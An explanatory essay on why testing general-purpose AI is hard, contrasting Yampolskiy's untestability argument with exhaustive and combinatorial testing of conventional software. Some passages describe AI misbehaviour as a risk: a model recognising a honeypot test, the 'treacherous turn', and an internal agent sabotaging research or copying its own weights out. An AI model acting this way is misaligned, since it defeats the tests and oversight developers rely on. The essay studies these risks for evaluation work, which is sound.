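# Testing what AI systems can do: why ability can outrun evaluation, and why general-purpose software is hard to test

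## The argument that testing falls behind training

Developers of artificial intelligence learn what a new system can do mainly by testing it. They score it on a set of tasks, called a capability evaluation (or "evaluation"), and use the scores to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Software engineers have tested programs for decades, but mostly narrow systems, which are built for one task and have a known set of possible inputs and a statement of what the program should do. A general-purpose system such as ChatGPT accepts open-ended requests in many domains, and nobody has a complete list of its uses. Researchers disagree about how much testing can reveal about such a system and whether the results can arrive before it is dangerous.

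Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is among the most pessimistic. In *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined that GPT-4 had come out of training at about human ability and that its developer, OpenAI, then spent nine months training GPT-5 from there. Two months in, the model becomes superintelligent, which Yampolskiy defines as superior to all humans in all domains. Training continues, and the system is already dangerous by the time anyone starts testing it. Yampolskiy said the example was hypothetical and that he had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI has since released GPT-5, which was not superintelligent, but this settles little because the example is about a model becoming dangerous before testing begins.

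A good test at the end of training is early enough for some dangers, such as misuse by customers, because the developer can still decline to release the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept this in principle, but add that a powerful model with aims its developers did not intend could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that an AI agent inside a company could, for example, sabotage research or copy its own parameters to outside machines. Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that testing used to come before the decision to deploy, but that now the system may be dangerous during testing.

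### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training.

In pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming,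 from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

No one writes the model's abilities in by hand. Yampolskiy compared training to watering an alien plant and then examining it to find out what has grown. He also told Fridman that after six months of training, discovering even the basic capabilities might take two or three years, though he gave no source for that figure.

A training run is one continuous process of this kind. During a run, engineers periodically save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, so that they do not lose the whole run if hardware fails. Each checkpoint is also a working model, which a team can load on other machines and test while the run continues. The nine-month example therefore assumes that the developer tests no checkpoints, or does not test them well enough, between the second month and the ninth. The example also fits pre-training better than post-training.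 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers in post-training typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their requirements, and a growing share of recent gains has come from that stage.

### What an evaluation measures

Some evaluations look like school exams. The widely used MMLU has undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. A computer can mark either against an answer key. Other evaluations are closer to practical work, such as finding a class of security flaws in software or trying to influence human volunteers under controlled conditions.

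A test score supports a fairly modest prediction. Barnett and Thiergart explain that if a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, it will probably answer about the same share of further questions from that set. Real tasks do not come from the set, and the model may do worse on them because they are messier, or better because an attacker can approach them in ways the evaluators never tried.

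Evaluations of this sort measure capability, which is what a system can do when someone sets it up well and it tries. A model may be capable of writing a computer virus but refuse nearly every request for one. Researchers call such tendencies "propensities" and study them with different tests. One is the honeypot, a staged situation in which the model could do harm apparently unobserved. Researchers learn much more from bad behaviour in a honeypot than from good behaviour, since a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Yampolskiy told Fridman much the same about tests for dangerous systems generally, saying that they can detect danger but cannot rule it out.

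His nine-month example is about capability, but he often moves from there to tendency, especially the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when a system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The two claims need separate evidence, because a test could measure a model's abilities perfectly without showing what the model will do with them.

### The four premises

Yampolskiy did not set out his argument step by step in the interview. Put together from what he said there and has written elsewhere, it rests on four premises:

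1. Nobody can forecast, before a training run, what abilities the model will have at the end of it.
2. Nobody adequately measures those abilities while the run is under way.
3. Tests find only the abilities and faults that testers think to look for.
4. A general-purpose system has neither edge cases nor known right answers to test against.

On this view, forecasting doesn't work, so developers can't decide in advance whether a training run is safe to start. They have to measure instead, and they measure too late. These two claims are enough to produce the nine-month example. The claims about what testers look for and about right answers don't depend on timing. They would apply even if testers had years to study a finished model that never changed again. Daniel Faggella, host of the podcast The Trajectory, uses the name "untestability" hypothesis in his notes to The Trajectory's *The Blacker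 the Box, the Bigger the Risk*, where he ties it to unknown powers that may already exist in current models.

Yampolskiy told Fridman that a training run could go ahead if people could register beforehand exactly what the next model would be able to do, and then turned out to be right about all of it. In his papers, he accepts that more limited prediction is possible. He wrote in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), he accepts that "scaling laws", the regular relations between the size of a training run and a model's general performance, make overall trends predictable, and that some specific abilities may be predictable too. He denies that anyone can reliably foresee all of them.

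He formally defines the monitorability of an AI system A as a map M(A): I → P(U), where I is the set of possible inputs, U is a set of advanced capabilities, and P(U) is the set of all subsets of U. For each input, the observer has to name the combination of advanced capabilities that might appear, which could be none. With ten capabilities, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. Monitorability is high only if the observer can name the combination accurately for every input. Almost any complex program would score badly by that standard, so the definition doesn't settle how useful a partial forecast might be.

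Yampolskiy argues that assessing a system's state during training requires stopping it from learning, and he compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. The parallel is loose, because a saved copy, or checkpoint, can be tested while the original system keeps learning. His stronger argument is that a sufficiently general system can pick up new skills after training, so even a complete record of the training run would not show everything it might later do.

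When Fridman asked for an example of a system with hidden capabilities, Yampolskiy named GPT-4 and argued that tests find only what people look for. He compared it to a savant who can multiply 20-digit numbers in their head. You might never find this out in conversation, because "you have to know to ask." The problem is familiar in commercial software. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing business systems, conventional quality assurance depends on engineers listing the ways a program can fail and writing a test for each, but AI systems fail in ways nobody has listed. One objection comes from research on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Some researchers argue that smaller models had weaker versions of these abilities all along. Yampolskiy answers that this doesn't help with an ability nobody has tested for in a model of any size.

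An edge case is an input at or near a boundary where a program's required behaviour changes, and programmers' mistakes tend to cluster there. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy gave the example of a program that schedules flights. A tester can check that it never books a departure later than the date on which the traveller has to arrive, because the boundary and the correct behaviour on each side of it are known. It is unclear where the boundaries are for a system that does original physics, or who could say in advance what the right output is or whether an invention will turn out to be harmful. Yampolskiy told Fridman that general systems have an "infinite test surface" and no edge cases. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) had already raised the questions of what would count as an edge case for general intelligence and what data a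 standard test would use, but left both open.

### Fridman's reply

Fridman answered that companies test each model internally and build up intuitions from using it, so they learn something about GPT-5 from GPT-4. He could not see how development would leap from a system that helps people write emails to one that destroys civilisation. He thought progress would be gradual enough for people to anticipate the kinds of risk ahead, if not their exact form, and to prepare defences.

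Fridman asks much less of a forecast than Yampolskiy, who wants a complete and exact list of abilities before the training run. Fridman would settle for knowing roughly what sort of trouble to expect. Both could be right about what is possible and still disagree about whether to start the run. The choice between their positions depends on how much ability grows from one model to the next, compared with how much it must grow to become dangerous. Fridman's position assumes that each step is small by comparison and that warning signs come before the danger. Barnett and Thiergart consider the second assumption poorly supported, since a single improvement could bring the warning sign and the dangerous ability at the same time.

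Yampolskiy replied that the issue was a general capability to learn, like a child's, and did not defend the size of the leap in his example. He said a system might be unimpressive when it is tested and deployed, then become dangerous as it encounters more of the world. This differs from the nine-month argument, in which the ability existed but nobody had measured it. Here the ability does not yet exist at the time of testing, so no test of present ability could find it, however thorough.

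Fridman also asked why, even if GPT-4 has undiscovered abilities, anyone should expect them to be orders of magnitude greater than its known ones. An unsuspected talent for Chinese poetry, he suggested, would threaten no one. Yampolskiy answered with the example of the savant, which shows that a large ability can go unnoticed beside ordinary ones, but he didn't estimate how often that happens in AI models.

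### Testing and proof

Testing a program means running it on some inputs and examining the outputs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program meets its specification, a statement of the correct behaviour for every permitted input, so it also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

Yampolskiy accepts that this works for small deterministic programs and would like the same assurance for AI, but he doubts that it is available. A proof about fixed code may no longer hold once the code rewrites itself. Many of the properties people care about concern the physical world or someone's state of mind, and nobody knows how to write those into a theorem. Something else also has to check the software that checks the proof. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he also cites a result that no general automated procedure can verify, for every possible agent, that it conforms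 absolutely to a given set of rules. The result rules out only a method that works for every agent, so a proof about one particular program may still be possible.

He told Fridman that more effort can raise confidence to 99.9% and beyond, but never to 100%, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually go wrong. Such a system would make about 3 × 10^18 decisions, so an error rate of one in a trillion would produce about three million errors. This is a good reason to distrust a sample of test results, even one with no failures. It applies less directly to proof, because a sound proof covers all of those decisions at once, and the doubt is about whether the proof is sound and whether the specification describes the right behavior.

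Testing usually gives firm knowledge in one direction only. A single failure establishes that a program has a fault, and a single success at a task establishes that a model has an ability, which is why Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations give lower bounds on capability. A search that finds no fault, or no dangerous ability, establishes far less. The same difficulty faces anyone who tries to test for general intelligence itself. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025)

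 is a proposal for such a test. Several of its requirements cover effectively unlimited sets of cases, so it substitutes finite collections of cases, which can support a claim without establishing it. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that a tester can try every one and knows the right output for each. For such a program, a complete set of passed tests amounts to a proof.

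## How a tic-tac-toe program can be tested completely

Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions for a tester to check a program completely. Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold an X or an O, so there are 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill the board. Most of these can't occur in a game. X moves first and the players alternate, which rules out a board with five Xs and one O, and play stops at the first line of three, which rules out a board where both players have one. *Information Compression and Performance Evaluation of Tic-Tac-Toe's Evaluation Function* (2022) reports that 5,478 positions remain. The game is over in 958 of them, which make up the UCI Machine Learning Repository's public data set *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991). That leaves 4,520 positions in which a player has to move.

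The number falls further if rotated and mirrored boards count as the same position. A square has eight symmetries, so only 765 of the 5,478 positions are different. The tester can use this shortcut to work out the right answers, because rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning, but not to choose which positions to test. A program might defend the top-left corner correctly and have a typing mistake in the line of code that handles the bottom right. Unless the program first turns every board to a standard orientation, the tester has to run all 4,520 positions.

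### Finding the right move

The right answers come from minimax search, which works backwards from finished games. A finished board scores +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw. The value of an unfinished position is the highest value among the positions that can follow it if it is X's turn, and the lowest if it is O's turn. Every move fills one of the nine squares, so no game lasts more than nine moves and the calculation always ends.

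Take this position, with X to move:

```
X | X | .
O | O | .
X | . | O
```

X can win at once by playing the top-right square, so that move is worth +1. If X plays middle right, X blocks O's row, but O then has to block the top row and the game ends in a draw, worth 0. If X plays bottom middle, O completes the middle row and wins, worth −1. The position is therefore worth +1, and only the top-right square keeps that value. The same calculation gives the empty board a value of 0, since two perfect players always draw.

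A script that tests a tic-tac-toe program needs four steps:

1. Generate every position that legal moves can reach from the empty board.
2. Calculate the minimax value of each one.
3. Give each unfinished position to the program and read its move.
4. Report an error if the move is illegal or leads to a position with a worse value than the best one available.

None of this takes much computing. Martin Mueller, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, wrote a script for the second step as sample code for a course. ProB, a tool that explores every state a system can reach, covers all 5,478 positions and the 16,168 transitions between them in about 200 milliseconds, according to *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition Systems with ProB* (2026).

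A program that passes all 4,520 tests never gives up a forced win or draw. The script enforces this specification, and someone has to choose it. Minimax values of this kind do not distinguish a quick win from a slow one, so a customer who wants the quickest win needs a different specification and set of answers.

### The same test on a neural network

The four steps don't depend on how the program works inside. It could be a page of handwritten rules or a neural network with millions of parameters that nobody can interpret. The tester needs only a finite list of inputs and the right answer to each.

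Testing each board once is enough only if the program meets two conditions. It must give the same move every time it is given the same board, because otherwise one correct answer does not guarantee the next. Its move must also depend only on the board. If the move also depends on how the game reached that board, the input is the whole sequence of moves, and there are more inputs to test. There are 255,168 complete games, by the count in *Canonical and Reduced Game Trees for Tic-Tac-Toe*, and another 294,778 unfinished sequences, counting the empty board. A computer can still try them all.

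Researchers usually test AI systems on tic-tac-toe by having them play a number of games, which is a much weaker test than checking every position. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), language models played 100 games against each of several opponents, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 against an optimal player. But a player makes at most five moves in a game, so 100 games can show the model at most 500 of the 4,520 positions, and probably far fewer, because good players repeat the same moves. To test the model completely, someone would have to switch off the randomness in its answers and show it every position in one fixed wording, and the result would hold only for that wording.

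A perfect record on one set of games also doesn't show how a program will play outside that set. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) trained AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on one variant of the game. Moving first, AlphaZero won every game against a minimax opponent on that variant, but not on a slightly different one. Minimax won all its games as first player on both variants because it recalculates its moves from whatever rules it is given.

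### Choosing cases when there are too many

Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers pick a few to stand for the rest. They divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat the same way (equivalence partitioning) and test around the edges of each class (boundary value analysis).

Suppose a program prices parcels by weight in whole grams. Up to 2,000 g costs £4, from 2,001 to 10,000 g costs £7, and from 10,001 to 30,000 g costs £12. It should reject anything heavier, and anything of zero weight or less. There are five classes and four boundaries, so the tester tries the weights on either side of each boundary:

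| Boundary | Weights to test | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest valid weight | 0 g and 1 g | reject, £4 |
| First price change | 2,000 g and 2,001 g | £4, £7 |
| Second price change | 10,000 g and 10,001 g | £7, £12 |
| Highest valid weight | 30,000 g and 30,001 g | £12, reject |

If the programmer wrote "less than 2,000" instead of "2,000 or less", only a parcel of exactly 2,000 g would get the wrong price. Tests at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 g would pass, but a test at 2,000 g would fail and reveal the error.

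The method assumes that the inputs in a class succeed or fail together, just as testing one corner of the tic-tac-toe board assumes that the other three behave the same way. Suppose the parcel program still contains an old promotion that takes £1 off parcels between 5,000 and 6,000 g. All eight tests pass, even though 1,001 weights get the wrong price. A tester who works only from the specification has no reason to check the boundary at 5,000 g, because it exists only in the code.

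Sometimes a tester can prove the assumption. Carneal (2021), in *Printing floating points*, quotes a programmer on how to test a converter from numbers to text, where mistakes are most likely when the number gains a digit. The programmer suggests testing only 9 to 11 and 99 to 101, provided one can first prove that a converter that works up to 11 also works from 12 to 98, and so on for larger numbers. A few tests then cover every case, but without the proof the tester is relying on a reasonable guess about how the programmer wrote the code.

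### Faults that need a combination

Real programs take several inputs at once, and some faults appear only when particular values occur together. Slides published by NASA (2012) describe a failure when an altitude adjustment is set to 0 metres and the flow volume is below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing each setting separately could easily miss it, but testing every combination soon becomes impossible. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10^20 combinations.

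In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied how many conditions it takes to trigger a software failure. They used 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. They found that no failure in this software needed more than six conditions, and most needed only one or two. In the NASA system, 67% of failures depended on a single input value, 93% on at most two and 98% on at most three, according to Kuhn, Lei and Kacker's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2008).

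Covering all small combinations of inputs takes far fewer tests than covering all combinations. With 20 inputs of ten values each, testing everything would take 10^20 tests. But each test includes 4,845 different groups of four inputs, so Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 tests could include every combination of values for every group of four. They called this "pseudoexhaustive" testing because most real inputs have far more than ten values, so the tester must first sort the values into classes and assume that the program treats all values in a class the same way.

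A later experiment tried the idea on a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 41 versions into which researchers had put realistic faults. The module had 12 inputs with between two and ten values each, which makes 460,800 combinations. Kuhn and colleagues found that tests covering every pair of values detected only 53% of the faults, while tests covering combinations of up to five detected all of them. The full set, which covered combinations of up to six, took 17,000 tests. That is far fewer than 460,800, though testing every combination would still have been possible.

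The limit of six comes from recorded failures, and a fault that needs ten conditions may never be recorded because nobody has triggered it. The records are also incomplete, since only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions. Still, the pattern has held up fairly well. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian security research centre, covered more kinds of software and reported no failure that involved more than six variables. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the method as "effectively exhaustive" but states that it does not guarantee finding every defect. The 2004 paper notes that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. All of these methods also need a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether each output is right.

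### The Pentium division fault

Arithmetic has an exact specification, and some arithmetic functions are practical to test completely. A function that takes one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. According to a developer's note in the source code of Oil Shell, a command-line program, testing them all took 12 minutes without splitting the work across processors. At that speed, testing a function that takes one 64-bit number would take about 98,000 years. Division takes two numbers, so even 32-bit division has 2^64 possible inputs.

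Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided incorrectly for a very small share of those pairs. The chip divided in steps, as in long division, and at each step it looked up the next digit of the answer in a 2,048-entry table. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. A division reached one of them only if the chip's adding circuit produced an unlucky result several times in a row, so about one random division in nine billion went wrong. The error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, but rarely it reached the fourth significant digit. Intel found the fault in its own testing in May 1994, after the chip was on sale, and considered it trivial. That October a mathematics professor named Nicely noticed that three different Pentiums gave the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

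A tester who tried a billion random divisions would most likely have seen nothing wrong. Boundary tests based on the specification would not have helped much either, because the numbers that failed are not special in ordinary arithmetic. The boundary was in the implementation, as it was with the parcel program's old promotion.

The table was small enough to check completely, but a complete check is reliable only if the expected values are correct. Intel blamed the fault on a script that had left out five entries. Ken Shirriff, who read the table from the chip under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that suggested a mathematical mistake. In his account, Intel used the wrong formula to decide which entries needed a 2. If he is right, checking all 2,048 entries against Intel's formula would have found no errors,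 while checking them against the correct formula would have exposed the fault.

### Checkers and chess

Games show how far complete checking can go with exact rules and years of computing. A game is "strongly solved" when researchers know the result of perfect play from every position, as they do for tic-tac-toe. A game is "weakly solved" when they know the result of perfect play from the starting position and have a strategy that achieves it.

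Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues reported in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that they had weakly solved the game. Their project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak. They worked backward from finished games to calculate the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They then searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached those positions, which took roughly 10^14 computations. Perfect play leads to a draw, and a program that follows their strategy never loses.

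The checkers calculation provides less than the tic-tac-toe script. The 39 trillion positions are fewer than one in ten million of the total, and the search could skip most of the rest because a perfect player never needs them. If another checkers program reached one of the skipped positions, testers would have no ready answer to check its move against. Because the calculation was so large, its answers also needed testing. Schaeffer and colleagues had to guard against programming bugs and data transmission errors, and other people independently verified some of the results.

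Chess is much further from a solution, with somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, but its endings with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, are strongly solved. Two programmers completed free tables of these endings in 2018, after five months of computing. The tables take up 18.4 terabytes and cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions with exactly seven pieces, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

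A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, and going from seven pieces to eight multiplies the number of positions by about 90. In February 2026 Lichess released tables for the eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path. These are 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in real games. Lichess' *Op1* describes the full set as "not on the horizon". In May 2026 Ronald de Man, who wrote the software behind the seven-piece tables, released a program that can in principle generate the rest. He estimated in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, posted under the name syzygy, that the full set would need 1.5 to 2 petabytes of storage, and he did not expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030.

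For positions in the endgame tables, a tester can mark a neural network's chess as strictly as its tic-tac-toe. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) did this with Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. It compared the program's moves with perfect play in three- and four-piece endings, and measured the errors of the network alone and of the network combined with search. Outside the tables this is impossible, because no human or computer knows what perfect play is in the opening or middle game (University of Alberta slides, 2024). A tester can still find out which of two programs wins more often, but cannot count either one's mistakes.

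## What is missing when the program is general

Testers of a conventional program can try every input if there are few enough. If there are too many, they can choose test cases using their knowledge of where the program's behaviour should change and what it should do on each side of that change. A general-purpose system offers none of these advantages in full. Engineers still successfully test some conventional programs that lack one or two of them, so it helps to know which missing advantages make testing hard.

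### Counting the inputs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens (about 15 English words). Chess has at most about 10^50 positions. A computer running a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have finished fewer than 10^27 tests.

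Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so the count overstates the task. Suppose that only ten tokens make sense at each point in a sentence. That leaves 10^20 prompts of 20 tokens, which would take about 3,200 years to test at a billion a second. Each extra token would multiply the count by ten, so there would be 10^50 prompts of 50 tokens, and people often send prompts of thousands of tokens.

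A model that works in several steps takes in more input as it goes. When it repairs a fault in a company's software, for example, it reads files, web pages and error messages, and much of what it reads depends on what it did earlier. A tester who writes the first prompt has therefore chosen only the beginning of the input. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that generative systems can also give different outputs for the same input.

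However, a program with a huge number of inputs can be tested well. If the parcel-pricing program had no maximum weight, it would have unlimited inputs, but a handful of weights around the price changes would still be a sensible test because the tester can sort the weights into a few classes.

### No branches to read

Testers can find these classes in the specification or in the code. Code contains branches, where the program does one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. The parcel program's forgotten promotion would appear as a branch that applies only to weights between 5,000 and 6,000 g, and a tester who read it would know to try a weight in that range. Tools that measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs, would also show that the eight boundary tests never ran the promotion's code.

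A neural network has no such line. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, in much the same way for every input, and what the network has learned is in its parameters. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that one random input was enough to run 100% of the code of most of the networks they tested. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small unit in the network that combines several numbers into one output, and it counts as covered if at least one test pushes that output above a chosen threshold:

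neuron coverage = (neurons above the threshold on at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

The single input that ran all the code activated less than 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues argued that a mistake may go unnoticed in a neuron that no test has activated, much as it may in a line of code that no test has run. They imagined a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Few photographs show a red nose, so ordinary testing might never reveal that the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car.

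Their own measure could miss this mistake. Testing with a picture of a red car and then a picture of a pale face would cover both neurons without ever activating them together. Software faults that need a combination of settings are hard to find for the same reason, and some researchers have borrowed the remedy for those faults, combinatorial testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepCT, which applies it to the neurons within each layer of a network.

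Pei and colleagues built a program, also called DeepXplore, that starts from ordinary inputs and adjusts them step by step, both to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task give different outputs. They ran it on 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total and found thousands of errors. A steering network from Nvidia correctly turned left on a picture of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

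These are real faults, but the search for disagreement could have found them without much help from coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested coverage more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard methods of making adversarial inputs (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) so that the methods also raised neuron coverage. They then produced 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks and checked whether sets with higher coverage caused more errors. Coverage and errors had a strong positive correlation in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results.

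Another weakness of neuron coverage is that it depends on the threshold the tester chooses. In an example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same input covers four of a network's six neurons at a threshold of 0 but only one at 0.75, so a tester could report 67% or 17% coverage for the same test.

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, but they do not call it useless. Their study also counts only adversarial errors as faults, and coverage might be worth measuring for other reasons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make this point about a different study in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a fault usually covers less of the program than a broad set of passing tests, but people don't conclude from this that the broad set is worthless.

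Kim and colleagues criticize coverage for other reasons. They examined Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure that does without the threshold. It uses the variance of each neuron's output, meaning how widely the output spreads across the tests, and how the outputs of different neurons vary together. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the tester has run more tests.

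The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that would lower the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the tester keeps all four and ends at 62.5. If the +10 and −10 tests come first, the tester ignores the other two and the figure stays at 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that order alone could lower coverage by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Any division of a neuron's output into "covered" and "not covered" is somewhat arbitrary, because the output is a continuous quantity, whereas a line of code either runs or does not.

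Most of this work used image networks, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried several coverage measures on language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs altered with random noise. Coverage apparently depended on how novel an input was, whether or not the model got it wrong. It tracked variety better, rising with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the range of categories they came from in 30 of 33. That makes it a reasonable check against a repetitive set of tests, though not much help in finding faults.

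*Qwen-Scope* (2026) looks for units that people can interpret. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. It treats each feature as a "micro-capability" and describes a benchmark by the features its questions activate. If many questions in a benchmark activate the same features, the benchmark is redundant. Two benchmarks that activate nearly the same features probably measure much the same thing.

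By listing which features are active during a test, testers could find that a thousand questions exercise only a few parts of a model. But the list would not identify the model's abilities, since an ability may need several features together, and it would not show whether the model's answers were right.

### Knowing whether an answer is right

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker used the term "non-testable" for programs that have no test oracle, or for which working out the right output is too difficult in practice. One common kind is a program that someone writes to find an answer nobody knows.

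People often give general-purpose systems requests like this. A tester can run code or put a mathematical proof through a proof checker, but a forecast of next year's wheat price can't be checked until next year, and experts may never agree on whether a business plan is good. Even a question with a definite answer can be hard to mark. Pei and colleagues note that a security professional has trouble deciding whether a file is malicious without running it.

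*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Earl Barr and colleagues, sorts oracles by where they come from. A specification is the most direct source. Without one, a tester can sometimes use an earlier version of the program or another program that does the same job. Some failures, such as crashes, are obvious without any of these, and a person has to judge the remaining cases. Checking for crashes is of little use in testing language models, because a model can give a wrong answer in fluent English without any sign of trouble.

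DeepXplore tested neural networks by comparing them with each other. If one self-driving car turns left and the rest turn right in the same situation, at least one is probably wrong. This method doesn't need a person to mark the answers, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the networks share, and networks trained on similar data may well share some.

Metamorphic testing doesn't require a second program. The tester runs the same program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Suppose a tester wants to check a program that calculates sines but doesn't know the sine of 37°. The sine of an angle always equals the sine of 180° minus that angle, so the program should give the same result for 37° and 143°. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. It may still have a fault if they match, since a program that returns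 0 for every angle would also pass.

The method also applies to language. A tester could ask a model whether the hotel review "The room was clean and the staff were helpful" is positive or negative, then replace "helpful" with "obliging" and ask again. A different label would mean that one of the two answers was wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists 191 relations of this general kind. The researchers implemented 36 of them and ran 561,297 groups of tests on three models and four language tasks. They released their testing tool separately. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes metamorphic testing of language models as still underexplored.

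False alarms remain a major problem, because small changes of wording can change the meaning. If a tester replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive", a shabby hotel may start to sound like good value, and a model that changes its label may be right both times. The method also needs a relation that should hold between the two outputs. This is fairly easy to find when the outputs are labels, but what should stay the same in two business plans is much less clear.

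### Abilities nobody listed

An oracle helps only after someone has chosen what to test. In conventional software, testers also use the specification to make that choice. Every test of the parcel program comes from its price list, and anything the program does beyond that list is a mistake.

Language models have no equivalent list. Their developers choose training data and a training objective, such as predicting the next token, and may write rules about which requests the model should refuse, but they do not write down every ability the model is supposed to acquire. Weidinger and colleagues observe that people also find unplanned uses for computers and medicines, but that developers often make generative AI open-ended on purpose. Evaluators then have no precise target, and some try to measure "general intelligence". Weidinger and colleagues recommend measuring performance on particular tasks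 in realistic settings instead. This is sensible, but someone has to identify those tasks first.

Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a full list of GPT-4's capabilities would take a long time to write. Better marking won't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test for, as in his example of the savant.

Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that has also trained on genetic data and might recognise a biological threat that human specialists have missed. A specialist could hardly write a test for that ability without first knowing about the threat. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model may develop an ability that evaluators had considered and dismissed as implausible. Evaluators could miss fewer abilities by using more imagination and ruling out possibilities less confidently, but neither change would show that their list of tests was complete.

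One reply is that safety testers don't need a complete list of a system's abilities. They can start from the outcomes they fear, such as an attack on a power grid, and work backwards to the abilities someone would need. This makes the search much smaller. Results on familiar tasks may also give some indication of how well the system will do on unfamiliar ones. But even a few outcomes can be reached by very many routes, and Barnett and Thiergart think the analysis will probably miss some of them.

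Mathematical proof has the same problem, because a proof needs a statement to prove. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* quotes Gerwin Klein, a researcher in formal methods, as saying that if a system is meant to have truly unexpected behaviour, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". It also quotes Seshia and Sadigh's warning that engineers may not even be able to say which features of the surrounding world a model of the system should include.

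### Compilers as an intermediate case

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a machine. Its possible inputs are unlimited, because programs can be any length. But the definition of the programming language describes what each valid program should do, and the compiler is correct if its output does the same. Compilers therefore show what happens when a program has unlimited inputs and a specification.

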